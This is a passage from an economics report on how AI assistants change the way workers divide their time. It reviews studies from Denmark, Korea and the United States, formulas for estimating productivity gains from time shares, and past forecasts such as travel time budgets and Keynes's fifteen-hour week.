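The changes for meetings and Word are too small to distinguish from zero. The size of the email effect depends on who counts as a user. Among the 80% who used Copilot at all, the effect was about two hours a week in the second half of the experiment. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI and time allocation* (2025), covered 6,000 workers and reported three hours, or 25%.

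Regular users answered about as many email conversations as before, roughly 14 a week. In the formula, t fell and q stayed about the same, so e for email was close to zero. People use email to get other work done, and few want more of it. But the number of conversations may change once users' correspondents have Copilot too. Only about 12% of the typical participant's close coworkers had it.

About a quarter of the time that regular users saved came from email outside regular hours. If they didn't fill that time with other work, it became free time, which Danish payroll records would not show. The other 2.7 hours a week were saved within the working day, as longer stretches without email. It is unclear what people did in those stretches. The researchers found no increase in completed documents, but over half of the participants did not use Word regularly. People may have worked in other programs,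 read on paper or taken it easier.

Total meeting time could have stayed the same for two reasons. People might have held shorter meetings but more of them, as a behavioral budget would predict. Or employees might have been unable to change meetings on their own, the way they can change how they handle email. Dillon and colleagues favor the second explanation because time in recurring meetings, and in most of the meeting types they examined, also hardly changed. Having more colleagues with Copilot made no measurable difference, but even in the half of the sample where Copilot was more common, an average of only 37% of close coworkers had it.

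A much later survey shows the same split. Kemp's (2026) Gallup report from November, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that frequent AI users spend less time writing and searching for information, while most see no change in how much they collaborate. If colleagues have agreed to spend much of the working day together, the day will stay about as long until they agree on something else.

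### Korea: the same day with less effort

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, concluded that Korean workers take much of the gain from AI as rest. The two Bank of Korea economists surveyed a representative sample of 5,512 workers in May and June 2025. They asked how AI had changed the weekly hours each worker spent on each of their main tasks. They also asked workers to rate their current output against a pre-AI level of 100.

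The 37% of workers who had used AI in the previous week reported a 3.8% cut in working time, which averages 1.4% across all workers. About half of the users saved almost nothing. For those who did save time, a single task accounted for about 70% of the saving on average.

The correlation between the time people saved and the change in their output was 0.008, practically zero. Suh and Oh infer that workers finished the same tasks with less effort and spent the time they saved on breaks and idle time at the workplace, which they call on-the-job leisure. Among AI users, this leisure's share of the working day rose by 1.3 percentage points. The explanation is plausible for salaried staff who have a fixed amount to do and gain nothing by asking for more. It also fits their finding that, among people whose output had changed by the same amount, those who saved more time were more satisfied with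 their jobs.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Two analysts might each become twice as fast at writing reports. One writes the same number in half the time, and so reports a large time saving and no extra output. The other writes twice as many in the same hours, and so reports no time saving and a doubling of output. Across many such people, time saved and extra output would be negatively correlated even though AI had made all of them equally productive. A correlation near zero could come from a mixture of these people and others who gained on both counts, or from people guessing badly at both numbers. More than a third of users said their output had fallen since they began using AI, which suggests that many had trouble learning the tools or that some misunderstood the question.

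On these figures, extra breaks also account for less than half of the time saved. If users had spent the same time at work as before and rested for all the time they saved, the share of time spent resting should have risen by about three percentage points, rather than 1.3. The remaining time probably went to other tasks, as in Denmark, or to going home a little earlier.

Still, the Korean survey can detect breaks that the Danish one would tend to miss, because few people like telling an interviewer that they use a chatbot to take more breaks. Suh and Oh asked people separately for their total hours and the hours they actually worked, so a researcher can calculate the breaks without anyone having to admit to them.

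### American diaries: a longer week in exposed jobs

The most surprising result comes from the American time diaries that supplied the average day at the start of this report. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used diaries from 2004 to 2023 from 124,385 people aged 16 to 65, excluding the technology sector. The diaries don't record whether someone used AI, so the researchers scored each occupation's exposure to AI by how closely its task descriptions resemble the text of AI patents.

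After ChatGPT appeared, people in occupations more exposed to it worked longer hours. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week. Over the full twenty years, using a measure of exposure to AI in general, the same move was associated with 2.25 more hours. About half of that difference remained when the researchers compared each occupation only with itself over time. The leisure people lost was mainly time spent relaxing, socializing and traveling, not time on screens.

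To explain why a labor-saving tool would lengthen the week, they use a standard model of an employer who can't observe effort directly. The worker gets a fixed sum plus a share β of output, and output depends on effort, on productivity p, and on luck. If the worker's cost of effort rises with its square, the best share for the employer to offer and the effort that the worker then chooses are

β = p² / (p² + r × c × σ²)

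effort = β × p / c

Here r is the worker's dislike of risk, c is the cost of effort and σ² is the amount of luck in measured output. AI can raise effort by making an hour more productive, which raises p. It can also make monitoring more precise, which lowers σ² and lets the employer safely tie more pay to results. With every quantity set to 1, β and effort are both a half. If better monitoring halves σ², both rise to two thirds, an increase of a third with no change in what the worker can produce.

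In the simple version of this model, richer workers don't want more time off, so a productivity gain can only lengthen their hours. Boppart and Krusell attribute the shorter week to people wanting more time off as they get richer. Jiang and colleagues bring this effect back through bargaining power. Workers who capture part of the gain take some of it as leisure, while those who capture none do not. In line with this, hours rose more where a few employers dominate the local job market and in industries where competition passes the gains on to customers. Hours also rose more after 2020 in jobs that people could do from home and that were more exposed to AI monitoring.

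The extra 3.75 hours a week are hard to accept as an effect of ChatGPT. The figure rests on about one year of diaries after its release. Suppose the share of workers using ChatGPT was 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation than in the less exposed one. If those additional users did all the extra work, each would have had to add 12.5 hours a week. Employers' payroll reports put the average American workweek between 34 and 35 hours in both 2022 and 2023, so a jump of this size in exposed jobs would have needed a large fall elsewhere to keep the average in that range.

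Several other things could have produced the pattern. Exposed occupations are mostly office jobs, where working arrangements were still changing after the pandemic. Each person fills in a diary for one day, and the researchers multiply those hours by seven, so an occupation's average is noisy. The sample also includes unemployed people, listed under their last occupation, so a rise in employment would count as longer hours. The effect was stronger in regions where people searched for AI more often, which gives the researchers' explanation some support. The direction of the effect may be right, at least for some workers, but the size probably isn't.

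### Rising expectations

AI could lengthen some people's week even if nobody works more slowly. Suppose each member of a team writes ten reports a week, at four hours each. An AI assistant cuts the time per report to three hours, and for a while its users finish in 30 hours. Their manager notices and raises the norm to 13 reports, which takes users 39 hours. A colleague who gets no benefit from the assistant now needs 52 hours.

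Cowan suspected that rising standards did something like this to housewives, and there are signs of it in paid work. Lazer and colleagues asked workers whether their employers had expected more work since AI became available. Among workers who said almost everyone at their workplace uses AI, 66% said yes, compared with 25% of those who said only a few people do.

The gap is large, but AI use may not be its cause. Only 11% of the workers surveyed said almost everyone at their workplace uses AI, and such workplaces are probably concentrated in technology, finance and other demanding industries. A manager who pushes everyone to use AI may also demand more work in general. An employer who expects more work may want it done in the same hours, in which case the week would stay the same length and the employer would keep the gain.

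Some of the pressure comes from workers themselves. An international survey by the job site Indeed, reported by HR Dive around the end of 2025, found that people's main uses for the time AI saved included improving their current work and doing more of it. Once customers and managers have seen better work, it may be difficult to go back to the old standard.

AI can also move work from one person's week to another's. In Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, 20% of respondents said AI now handles at least one task they used to give to a coworker or contractor. The person who prompts the AI may save no time, or even spend a few extra minutes checking the answer, while a contractor loses an afternoon's paid work. A survey of time saved by AI users would not count the contractor's lost hours.

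### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Data | Main result on time | Bearing on a fixed week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dillon and colleagues | Random access to an assistant in 2023–24, with software logs | 3.6 fewer hours of email a week for regular users, same meetings | Mostly stays the same length, with less email in the evening |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Survey matched to official records to December 2024 | About 3% saved, recorded hours unchanged to within 2% | Paid hours hold steady |
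| Suh and Oh | Survey in mid-2025 | 3.8% less working time, more breaks | The day keeps its length but contains less work |
| Jiang and colleagues | Diaries for 2004–2023, exposure by occupation | 3.75 more hours a week | The week gets longer |
| Lazer and colleagues | Online survey in summer 2026 | Half of saved hours go to 8% of workers | Savings big enough to change a contract are rare |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as working time. Danish records contain the hours an employer pays for, while the Korean survey tries to isolate the hours people actually work. A person can be paid for 37 hours a week in each of two years but work 35 in one and 34 in the other. The Danish and Korean findings are compatible if paid hours stay fixed while the time people spend working within them changes. This matters for estimating output, because paid hours could stay the same while people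 either produce more or take longer breaks.

The American diaries conflict with the Danish records more directly, and part of the reason may be that one study compares occupations while the other compares users with nonusers. If an employer raises its expectations of everyone in a department, users and nonusers both stay later, and a comparison between them would miss the change. A comparison between occupations could detect it. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this and found that their 11 occupations accounted for a steady 20% of all hours worked in Denmark before and after chatbots arrived. If hours in those occupations had risen by a tenth, or roughly 3.75 hours, the share would have climbed to about 21.6%. An increase like the one in the American diaries therefore doesn't seem to have happened in Denmark. Danish unions and collective agreements may have protected workers, as Jiang and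 colleagues' argument about bargaining power would suggest.

The exposure score describes what AI could do in an occupation, but many people in highly exposed jobs don't use AI at all. It also picks out educated professionals, whose hours can change for many reasons unrelated to AI. Studies of actual users avoid these problems, but people who take up a new tool early tend to differ from their colleagues to begin with. Random assignment, as in the Copilot experiment, solves all of these problems, but only for the few months and few colleagues it covers.

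The years covered also matter, because the Danish records end in 2024 and the American diaries in 2023, when most people used AI to help with parts of a task. In Epoch AI's survey, workers reported saving time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work and on 53% of the tasks where it did most or all of the work. The average saving should grow as people hand over whole tasks more often.

For savings of an hour or two a week, a forecaster should assume that the paid week stays the same length and that the time goes mostly into other tasks, and partly into breaks and quieter evenings. The right assumption is less clear for the 9% of workers who say they save a day or more. A contract can recognize a day, unlike an hour, and a team that reliably finished its week's work by Thursday would have something concrete to bargain over. The long record suggests that any shortening of their week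 will come through an agreement or a law that covers many people at once, some years after the work got faster.

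## Estimating AI's gains from shares of time

Suppose AI makes a tenth of someone's work five times as fast. Work that took four hours of a 40-hour week now takes 48 minutes, which frees 3 hours and 12 minutes. If the paid week stays the same length, the gain in output depends on how the person uses that time, so estimating AI's effect requires an assumption about it. A common assumption is that people will keep spending the same share of their time on each task, which amounts to a behavioral budget for every task in the economy.

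### From a time share to an output figure

The elasticity e describes one activity on its own. For a whole week's work, we also need the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily people shift between tasks when one becomes cheaper than another. The economist Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, applies a standard formula to AI. If tasks that take up a share s of a person's time become β times as fast, total output changes by the factor

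((1 − s) + s × β^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

Here s is the share of time the task took before the speed-up, so 0.1 means four hours of a 40-hour week. β is the speed-up factor, so 5 means the task now takes a fifth as long. Output is a single measure of the value of everything the person does. The formula holds if total hours stay fixed and the person divides them to maximize output.

At σ = 0 the person needs the tasks in fixed proportions, like a teacher who has to plan one lesson for every lesson taught. The formula becomes 1/((1 − s) + s/β), because the person finishes the usual work sooner and uses the spare time to do slightly more of everything. As σ approaches infinity, the tasks become interchangeable, so the person drops the slow work and output rises by the full factor β.

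The share of time spent on a task stays constant when σ = 1. The person still spends four hours on the faster task and does five times as much of it. The formula as written divides by zero at σ = 1, but its value approaches β^s as σ approaches 1.

The time share after the speed-up is s × β^(σ−1) divided by ((1 − s) + s × β^(σ−1)). The table applies both formulas to Cunningham's example of a fivefold speed-up on 10% of a person's time.

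| σ | Time share afterwards | Hours in a 40-hour week | Amount of the faster work | Gain in total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 times as much | 8.7% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 1.9 | 2.4 times | 12.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 4.0 | 5 times | 17.5% |
| 2 | 35.7% | 14.3 | 18 times | 40% |
| Infinity | 100% | 40 | 50 times | 400% |

The 17.5% comes from adding up small improvements. If a task that takes 10% of the week becomes 1% faster, total output rises by about 0.1%. Charles Hulten published this rule, now called Hulten's theorem, in 1978. A fivefold speed-up is equivalent to about 162 steps of 1%, and if the task keeps its 10% share throughout, each step adds 0.1%, for a total of 17.5%. Later steps add less if the share shrinks and more if it grows. A small speed-up barely changes the share, so σ hardly matters in that case. Cunningham calculates that making half of someone's work 1.1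 times as fast raises output by between 4.8% and 5.0% for any σ from 0 to 2.

The estimate also depends on when researchers measure the share, unless σ = 1. If they find a 10% share after people have adopted the tool, the gains for σ = 0 and σ = 2 swap places. The fivefold speed-up then gives a gain of 40% at σ = 0, because the task must have filled over a third of the week before adoption, and 8.7% at σ = 2.

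*The Directions of Technical Change (2026)* arrives at the same threshold for tasks within a job. People who get better at a task spend more of their time on it only if σ is above 1, and that increase is a Jevons paradox for working hours.

For a task that takes up a small part of the week, σ nearly equals e. In broad comparisons, e is close to 1 for travel, but in the Copilot experiment it was close to 0 for email. A single value of σ is therefore unlikely to fit every task, and a calculation that uses σ = 1 throughout can be right on average but wrong about most tasks.

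### Baumol and the slow work that fills the day

In the σ = 0 row, the tasks that AI did not speed up grow from 90% of the week to almost 98%. However much AI speeds up the other task, output can't rise by more than 11%, because the tasks it did not speed up already take up nearly the whole week.

*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) makes this argument about whole economies. Buyers of manufactured goods such as air conditioners don't care how many hours of labor went into them, but in teaching or live music, the labor is what people are paying for. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of players' time, and audiences don't want it played faster. Wages in the two kinds of work rise together, because otherwise the musicians would eventually leave for the factories. The price of a concert, measured in factory goods, therefore keeps rising even though the players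 are no less efficient. Economists now call this Baumol's cost disease.

Baumol then considered two ways buyers might respond. In the constant-share case, the elasticity of demand is 1, so each sector's shares of spending and labor stay constant while the slow sector's output shrinks relative to the fast sector's. If people instead keep buying concerts and factory goods in the same ratio, workers have to move into the slow sector. Suppose each sector starts with half the workers and factory productivity grows by 2% a year. By Baumol's equations, the slow sector employs 73% of workers after 50 years and 88% after 100, and the economy's growth rate falls from 1% a year to about 0.5% and then 0.2%.

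In the American economy, σ seems to have been between 0 and 1. Nordhaus (2006), in *Baumol's Diseases*, found that sectors with stagnant technology had rising relative prices and falling relative output, and that their growing share of the economy slowed overall productivity growth in the second half of the twentieth century. Their relative output would not have fallen if buyers had kept the proportions fixed, and their share would not have grown if σ had been 1. However, the share could also have grown because richer people want more health care and schooling.

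Researchers who model AI and economic growth mostly set σ between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion (2026)*. The economists Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links" and conclude that, because of them, automation speeds up growth remarkably slowly. But the 0.5 to 0.67 range comes from estimates of how easily whole economies replace workers with machines, so applying it to how an office worker divides an afternoon is a guess by analogy.

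### Uplift on old tasks and on new tasks

Since σ is so uncertain, it helps to know what we can say without it. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems and where Cunningham works, proposes three measures of what it calls uplift, meaning the gain from AI:

- Uplift on old tasks is how many times longer the work people did before AI would take without it than with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the work they choose to do once they have AI.
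- Uplift in value is how many times more valuable their output is, when they are free to change what they do.

METR gives the example of a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed code changes), at an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer keeps spending four hours on each kind of work, so the day now produces four documents and eight pull requests. With AI, the old work would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new work would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests (a σ = 1 case), it rises by 41%.

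Under certain conditions, the uplift in value lies between the other two uplifts. With AI, the engineer could have done the old work in six hours and used the remaining two hours to do a third more of everything. If they chose a different mix, it must be worth at least as much, so value rises by at least 33%. Without AI, the new mix would take twelve hours, so the engineer could have done two thirds of it in an eight-hour day. They preferred four documents and four pull requests, so two thirds of the new mix is worth at most as much as the old mix, and the whole new mix is worth at most one and a half times as much.

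Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove the general result in *Formal Uplift*, drawing on the theory of price indices. The proof assumes that doing twice as much of every task doubles the value, and that people know how much AI helps them and choose their tasks accordingly. Real workers misjudge how much AI helps and which tasks to choose, and they also spend time learning a new tool for later use. METR accepts that this could reverse the order in practice.

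The gap between the limits grows quickly as the speed-up increases. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, and the engineer again splits the day evenly, the three measures are 67%, 124% and 200%. Surveys of the time AI saves at work mostly measure uplift on new tasks, which is the highest of the three.

### Cadillac tasks

The gap is widest for work that people do only because AI made it quick, which Cunningham and Whitfill call Cadillac tasks. In his earlier draft, Cunningham compared AI to a change that makes a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota while other cars' prices stay the same. A Toyota buyer who switches is better off, but by less than the old price difference.

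Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them used to write almost no software for himself. He began making personal apps when Claude could produce a working one from a single request, although earlier tools had already made the job much easier. Each app would once have taken months. Cunningham and Whitfill point out that he hadn't made such apps before, so their value to him must be less than the time they would have taken then, and may be far less.

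We can apply the formula to another of Cunningham's examples, in which he imagines spending five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. Measured on new tasks, he does almost 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, a gain of 99%. If he spent the same five minutes a day on literature reviews before ChatGPT (σ = 1), the gain is 4.9%. If σ is 2, he spent about three seconds a day on them before, effectively none, and the gain is 1%. He can tell which estimate is closest by remembering how much time he used to spend on literature reviews.

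METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Three differently worded questions about the value of their work gave medians between 1.4 and 2 times. The theory predicts a larger gain in speed than in value, as respondents reported, if people are adding low-value tasks.

The reported levels are much less reliable. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and in METR's own 2025 experiment developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by an average of 40 percentage points. Answers to two of the value questions should have matched but didn't. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the published work of only two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

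### Anthropic's estimate

One of the best-known national figures comes from Tamkin and McCrory (2025), who work for Anthropic. In *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, they concluded that existing AI models could add 1.8% a year to American labor productivity growth for ten years, about as much as total productivity growth since 2019.

They started with 100,000 conversations from Claude's website. For each one, Claude estimated how long a competent professional would need to do the task without AI, and how long the user had spent on it with Claude's help. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average, and Claude cut that by about 80%, which makes β about 5. They then matched the conversations to O*NET, an official list of the tasks in each American occupation.

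To estimate the gain for the whole economy, they took the logarithm of each task's speed-up and weighted it by the task's share of the occupation's working time and the occupation's share of all wages. They assumed that tasks absent from the conversations got no faster. METR summarizes the result as tasks that account for 11% of work, weighted by wages, becoming five times as fast. This gives a gain of 0.11 × ln 5, or about 0.18, which is 1.8 percentage points a year over the ten years they allowed for everyone to adopt AI.

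Hulten's theorem justifies estimating AI's gains from shares of time, but it holds exactly only for small improvements in a competitive economy without distortions. Cunningham and Whitfill show that applying it in this way to large improvements amounts to assuming a demand elasticity of 1 for each task, which means that workers keep spending the same share of their time on every task that AI speeds up. Tamkin and McCrory report a time saving of 87% for invoices, memos and similar documents. If office staff kept spending the same hours on these documents, they would write almost eight times as many or improve their quality by an equivalent amount, but few offices have a use for that many invoices.

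Tamkin and McCrory expect time shares to change, although their calculation keeps the shares fixed. They give the example of a home inspector who writes reports faster with AI but still has to drive to each house, so inspections become a larger part of the job. This is Baumol's argument, and it implies a σ below 1.

Tamkin and McCrory also had no record of how people divided their time to begin with, so they asked Claude to estimate how many hours a week a typical worker in each occupation spends on each task. It estimated, for example, that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. The speed-ups are Claude's estimates as well. In a test on 1,000 software tasks with known completion times, its time estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the true times, not much worse than the 0.50 for developers' own estimates. But the conversations don't show how long users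 spend checking or fixing the answers afterward. Tamkin and McCrory note that randomized trials have usually found smaller time savings, ranging from 56% to below zero.

In a later Economic Index report, Anthropic dropped the fixed shares within occupations and recalculated the figure for several values of σ:

| σ between tasks in the same occupation | Added productivity growth, points per year |
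|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 2.2 to 2.6 |

This is a large improvement, and it shows that varying σ within a plausible range changes the answer by a factor of about three. Anthropic kept the σ = 1 assumption between occupations, so programmers' share of all wages stays the same however much faster they work. Allowing for tasks Claude fails at lowers the σ = 1 figure to between 1.0 and 1.2 points.

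The choice of which tasks to count matters even more. The recalculation used a million conversations and counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times. Anthropic chose that cutoff because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year. Without the cutoff, the estimate would have been about 5 points a year.

METR argues that the original estimate is probably too high because each O*NET task covers many different pieces of work. One task, for example, covers all written translation. Claude may cut the time needed to translate a paragraph to a fifth but speed up contracts and poems much less, and people bring Claude the pieces it handles well. The share of time spent on translation could even stay constant, as the σ = 1 case requires, while translators spend some of it on pieces that weren't worth translating before. So a steady time share for a broad category doesn't rule out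 a lot of substitution within it.

### Measuring time shares before and after

Researchers could estimate σ from data if they knew how the same people divided their time before and after they got AI. Cunningham's equations imply that

σ = 1 + ln(R) / ln(β)

where R compares the odds of the time share, s/(1 − s), after adoption with the odds before. Suppose a task takes 10% of the week and becomes five times as fast. If its share then falls to 5%, σ is about 0.54 and total output rises by 12%. If the share rises to 20%, σ is 1.5 and output rises by 26%.

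Researchers would need to measure speed separately, because the same change in shares can come from a large speed-up with σ near 1 or a small one with σ further from 1. Blank and colleagues had browsing times but no measure of speed, so they had to assume a value for σ.

Useful data would cover every task in the same workers' week, including breaks. It would also cover similar workers without AI, since jobs change for other reasons. The categories must be narrow enough to show which documents people write, not just that they are writing. American time diaries record how long people work but not what they work on. The Copilot experiment came closest, but its logs recorded which program people were using, not which task they were doing.

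AI's effect on speed has become harder to measure as people have come to rely on AI. When METR (2026) repeated its experiment with software developers, it randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks assigned without AI, and one finished none of them. Others couldn't say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an AI agent did it. METR concluded that its central estimate was probably a bad guide to the real effect.

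Surveys of people who already use AI can fill the gap only by relying on their memories of how they used to work. Anthropic (2026) launched such a survey in April 2026 to learn about Claude's effects outside the conversations the company can see. To record how people work before they use AI, researchers would have to start with people who haven't adopted it yet or tasks it can't yet do.

They would also have to continue for years. Office work may adjust slowly as firms reorganize, much as travel does after a road opens, so a study of the first six months could find a σ well below the one that matters for a ten-year forecast. σ may also change as AI gets faster. Cunningham gives the example of a machine that turns lead into gold. A modest fall in the price of gold would hardly change what people make from it, but after a fall of 99% they might use it in place of steel and bronze.

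## Forecasts that relied on budgets and how they turned out

Nobody yet has years of data on how people divide their time once they use AI, but several older forecasts about time and technology can now be checked. One assumed stable budgets, and two others left them out.

### World travel to 2050

The most ambitious budget forecast is *The future mobility of the world population* (Schafer and Victor, 2000). It projected how far people in 11 regions would travel each year up to 2050, and by what means, assuming that people travel for 1.1 hours a day on average and spend a predictable share of their income on travel.

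How far people travel depends on their income, the share of it they spend on travel, and the price per kilometer. A person who spends $3,000 a year at 15 cents per kilometer covers 20,000 km. If their income doubles while the share and the price stay the same, they cover 40,000 km.

The time limit then determines how fast a person must travel to cover a given distance. At 1.1 hours a day, a person travels for about 400 hours a year. Covering 20,000 km in that time requires an average of 50 km/h, which is possible by car. Covering 40,000 km requires 100 km/h from door to door, which is too fast for a car in ordinary traffic, so the person has to make some trips by plane or fast train. If cars average 50 km/h and planes 260 km/h, including the journey to and from the airport, the person needs about 95 hours of air travel a year. That is about a quarter of the travel time but over 60% of the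 distance.

This reasoning led to a forecast that world travel would grow from 23 trillion passenger-kilometers (one person traveling one kilometer) in 1990 to 105 trillion in 2050. The average American would travel 58,000 km a year, 2.6 times as far as in 1990. In *Global passenger travel* (1999), the same two researchers expected car travel in rich regions to be falling by 2050, because cars would be too slow to fit the extra distance into the hour.

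Moriarty (2021), in *Global Passenger Transport*, reports that the forecast for 2020 was about 53 trillion passenger-kilometers and estimates that people traveled 48.2 trillion in 2018. The table compares that estimate with four forecasts someone could have made from 1990 figures.

| Forecasting method | World travel in 2018 (trillion passenger-km) |
|---|---|
| Travel continues to grow as fast as it did from 1950 to 1990 | 84 |
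| Schafer and Victor, assuming steady growth from 1990 to 2020 | 50 |
| Distance per person stays the same | 33 |
| Total distance stays the same | 23 |
| Moriarty's estimate of actual travel | 48 |

The forecast total is weak evidence for a stable time budget, even though its error of about 4% after 28 years is very small, because it comes almost entirely from the income assumption. Moriarty reports that Schafer and Victor assumed income per person would grow by 1.5% a year. Applying that rate and the growth in world population to the 1990 figure also gives 50 trillion, without assuming that people travel for an hour a day. The share of income that people spend on travel also varies more between countries than travel time does. In Schafer's comparison of national surveys, the standard deviation was 31% of the average for the money share and 15% for time.

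The time budget has to be tested against the vehicles people use. Schäfer (2007), in *Long-Term Trends in Global Passenger Mobility*, updated the model and expected planes and fast trains to grow from 10% of world travel in 2000 to about 30% in 2050. A straight line between those figures gives 17% for 2018, and Moriarty estimates that planes alone accounted for 18%. This fits the forecast, but Schäfer also notes that flying had become drastically cheaper, which would have raised its share even if people had no fixed time budget for travel. The forecast also depends a good deal on the size of the budget. When he raised it from 1.2 to 1.5 hours a day, the forecast share of fast travel in North America in 2050 fell from 55% to 44%.

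Rich countries are a harder test of Schafer and Victor's model. Lee Schipper and Adam Millard-Ball studied eight of them from 1970 to 2008 and found that travel by all vehicles, including planes, stopped growing relative to income per person in 2003, according to Transport & Environment's *Has passenger travel peaked*. Moriarty takes the peak in surface travel as some support for Schafer and Victor, since people who already drive for an hour a day can't go much farther by car. But Schafer and Victor also predicted that air travel would make up the difference, so that total travel would keep pace with income, and in these countries it didn't.

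Time use in the United States doesn't fit the idea of a fixed travel budget either. Miles driven per person peaked in 2004, and Dawid (2015), in *If Congestion Is Getting Worse, Why Are We Spending Less Time Traveling?*, reports researcher Michael Sivak's finding that total travel time was lower in 2014 than in 2004. If people had stopped driving more because they had used up their daily hour of travel, their travel time should not have fallen. The National Center for Sustainable Transportation's *Future Passenger Travel Demand in the United States* lists other proposed explanations, including the recession, fuel prices, congestion and the replacement of trips by online activities. The world total probably stayed close to the forecast because growth in poorer countries made up for the slowdown in richer ones.

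The pandemic then cut air travel to a fraction of its 2019 level. According to ACI World (2025), the airports' trade association, traffic had recovered to 94% of that level by 2023, at 8.1 trillion passenger-kilometers. The association expected 8.8 trillion for 2024, or 101%, in figures reprinted by Airport Suppliers. Before the pandemic, Airbus had forecast growth of 4.7% a year, which would have brought the 2024 total to about 11 trillion. Forecasters still expect growth, though less of it. Projections in *Managing transport demand* (2023), from the ITF, an intergovernmental transport body, imply that world travel will rise by a little under 80% between 2019 and 2050. Applied to Moriarty's estimate, that increase would give between 85 and 90 trillion in 2050, well short of 105 trillion.

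### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Keynes forecast in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. He thought people could then share the little remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. The Roots of Progress' *Why didn't we get the four-hour workday?* mentions similar forecasts by the engineer Charles Steinmetz and the designer Buckminster Fuller.

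Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, checked Keynes's essay against British data. Income per person in 2011 was a little over five times its 1931 level, so Keynes's growth forecast had come true 19 years early. Men's working hours, averaged over the year including holidays, had fallen only from 48 to 35 a week.

| Forecasting method | Men's weekly hours in 2011 |
|---|---|
| No change from 1931 | 48 |
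| Slow decline of 0.45% a year | 34 |
| Keynes, assuming steady progress toward 15 hours in 2030 | 19 |
| Actual | 35 |

The slow decline is the long-run rate that Boppart and Krusell found across countries. They estimated it partly from data after 1931, so the comparison favors it. Even so, a forecast of no change would have been more accurate than Keynes's.

Keynes thought people would work less once they had satisfied needs that don't depend on what others have. He conceded that a second kind of need, the desire to be better off than other people, "may indeed be insatiable." According to Crafts, economists have since proposed this desire as one reason his forecast was wrong. Other proposed reasons are that new products created new wants, advertising changed people's tastes, and higher pay made time off more expensive.

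Crafts adds that Keynes's forecast looks much better if we count hours over a whole lifetime. A 20-year-old British man in 1931 could expect about 169,000 waking hours outside paid work over the rest of his life. By 2011 this had risen 58% to about 268,000, which is more than Crafts thinks Keynes would have predicted. Over two thirds of the gain came in retirement. But these hours include housework, which men now do much more of, and leisure alone rose by 37 to 48%. Long retirements also help explain why the working week is still long, because people have to save for them while they work.

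### Telecommuting

Jack Nilles, a former NASA engineer, proposed in the 1970s that people could work at or near home and send information instead of traveling. *Telecommuting* (Nilles, Carlson and colleagues, 1976) presented this as a way to relieve rush-hour traffic in large American cities. An insurance company had already tried the idea. Nilles recalls in *The Original Report* that none of the problems his team had feared occurred, but the company's president ended the program because it was too radical. Thirty years later, the company was offering telecommuting again.

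Nilles was right that the work could be done this way, but for decades hardly anyone did it. According to Government Executive's *The Invention of Telecommuting* (2015), 3.2% of Americans worked mostly from home in 2000 and 4.5% did by about 2015. Even if the additional home workers had stopped commuting entirely and made no other trips instead, total commuting would have fallen by only about 1.3%.

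The US Department of Transportation made a more cautious forecast in 1993. It calculated that telecommuting would cut commuting by 2.3 to 4.5% over ten years, and total vehicle miles by 0.7 to 1.4%. The Public Interest Transportation Forum, an American transport policy site, added that other drivers would take some of the freed road space and that general growth in travel would probably far exceed the reduction.

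A forecaster who relied on the travel time budget and expected people to keep traveling for an hour a day would have been roughly right until 2019. But travel stayed up mainly because people kept commuting. Large numbers of people stopped commuting only after 2019, so Nilles's forecast was decades early and the budget forecast was not really tested until then. Workers in the Twin Cities didn't replace most of the lost travel, while English travel time fell only slightly.

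### What a budget adds to a forecast of no change

The simplest forecast of how long people will spend on something next year is the time they spent on it this year. A stable budget gives the same forecast, so steady hours are no evidence that the budget forecast is better. When hours change, both forecasts are wrong. In 1965, both would have predicted that American housewives would do 52 hours of housework a week in 1975, but they did about 44.

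A time budget also predicts how much people will do in the same hours when a tool gets faster. In Zahavi's Twin Cities figures, car speeds rose by a third between 1958 and 1970. A planner who expected people to keep driving the same distance would have predicted that they would save 17 minutes a day. One who expected them to keep driving for the same time would have predicted 32.5 km a day, close to the 32.3 km the survey found. Predicting distance from unchanged hours also requires a forecast of speed.

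This comparison isn't quite fair, because the planner would have needed to know the 1970 speed in advance, and Zahavi had calculated that speed from the distance itself. A fair test needs a separate measure of how much faster the tool has become.

Mokhtarian and Chen explain that standard travel models look for the least travel a person needs to complete a given set of activities, while models with a time budget look for the most attractive activities and destinations the person can reach in a given time. They also mention a more modest use of the budget, proposed in 1981, which is to check other models' forecasts against it. If a model forecasts that everyone will travel for two hours a day in 2050, something in it probably needs explaining.

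A forecaster can't tell from the budget whether people will want more of something or a better version of it. The forecaster has to choose a measure of the result beforehand, because almost any outcome can be described as higher quality afterward.

### Conditions for using a budget

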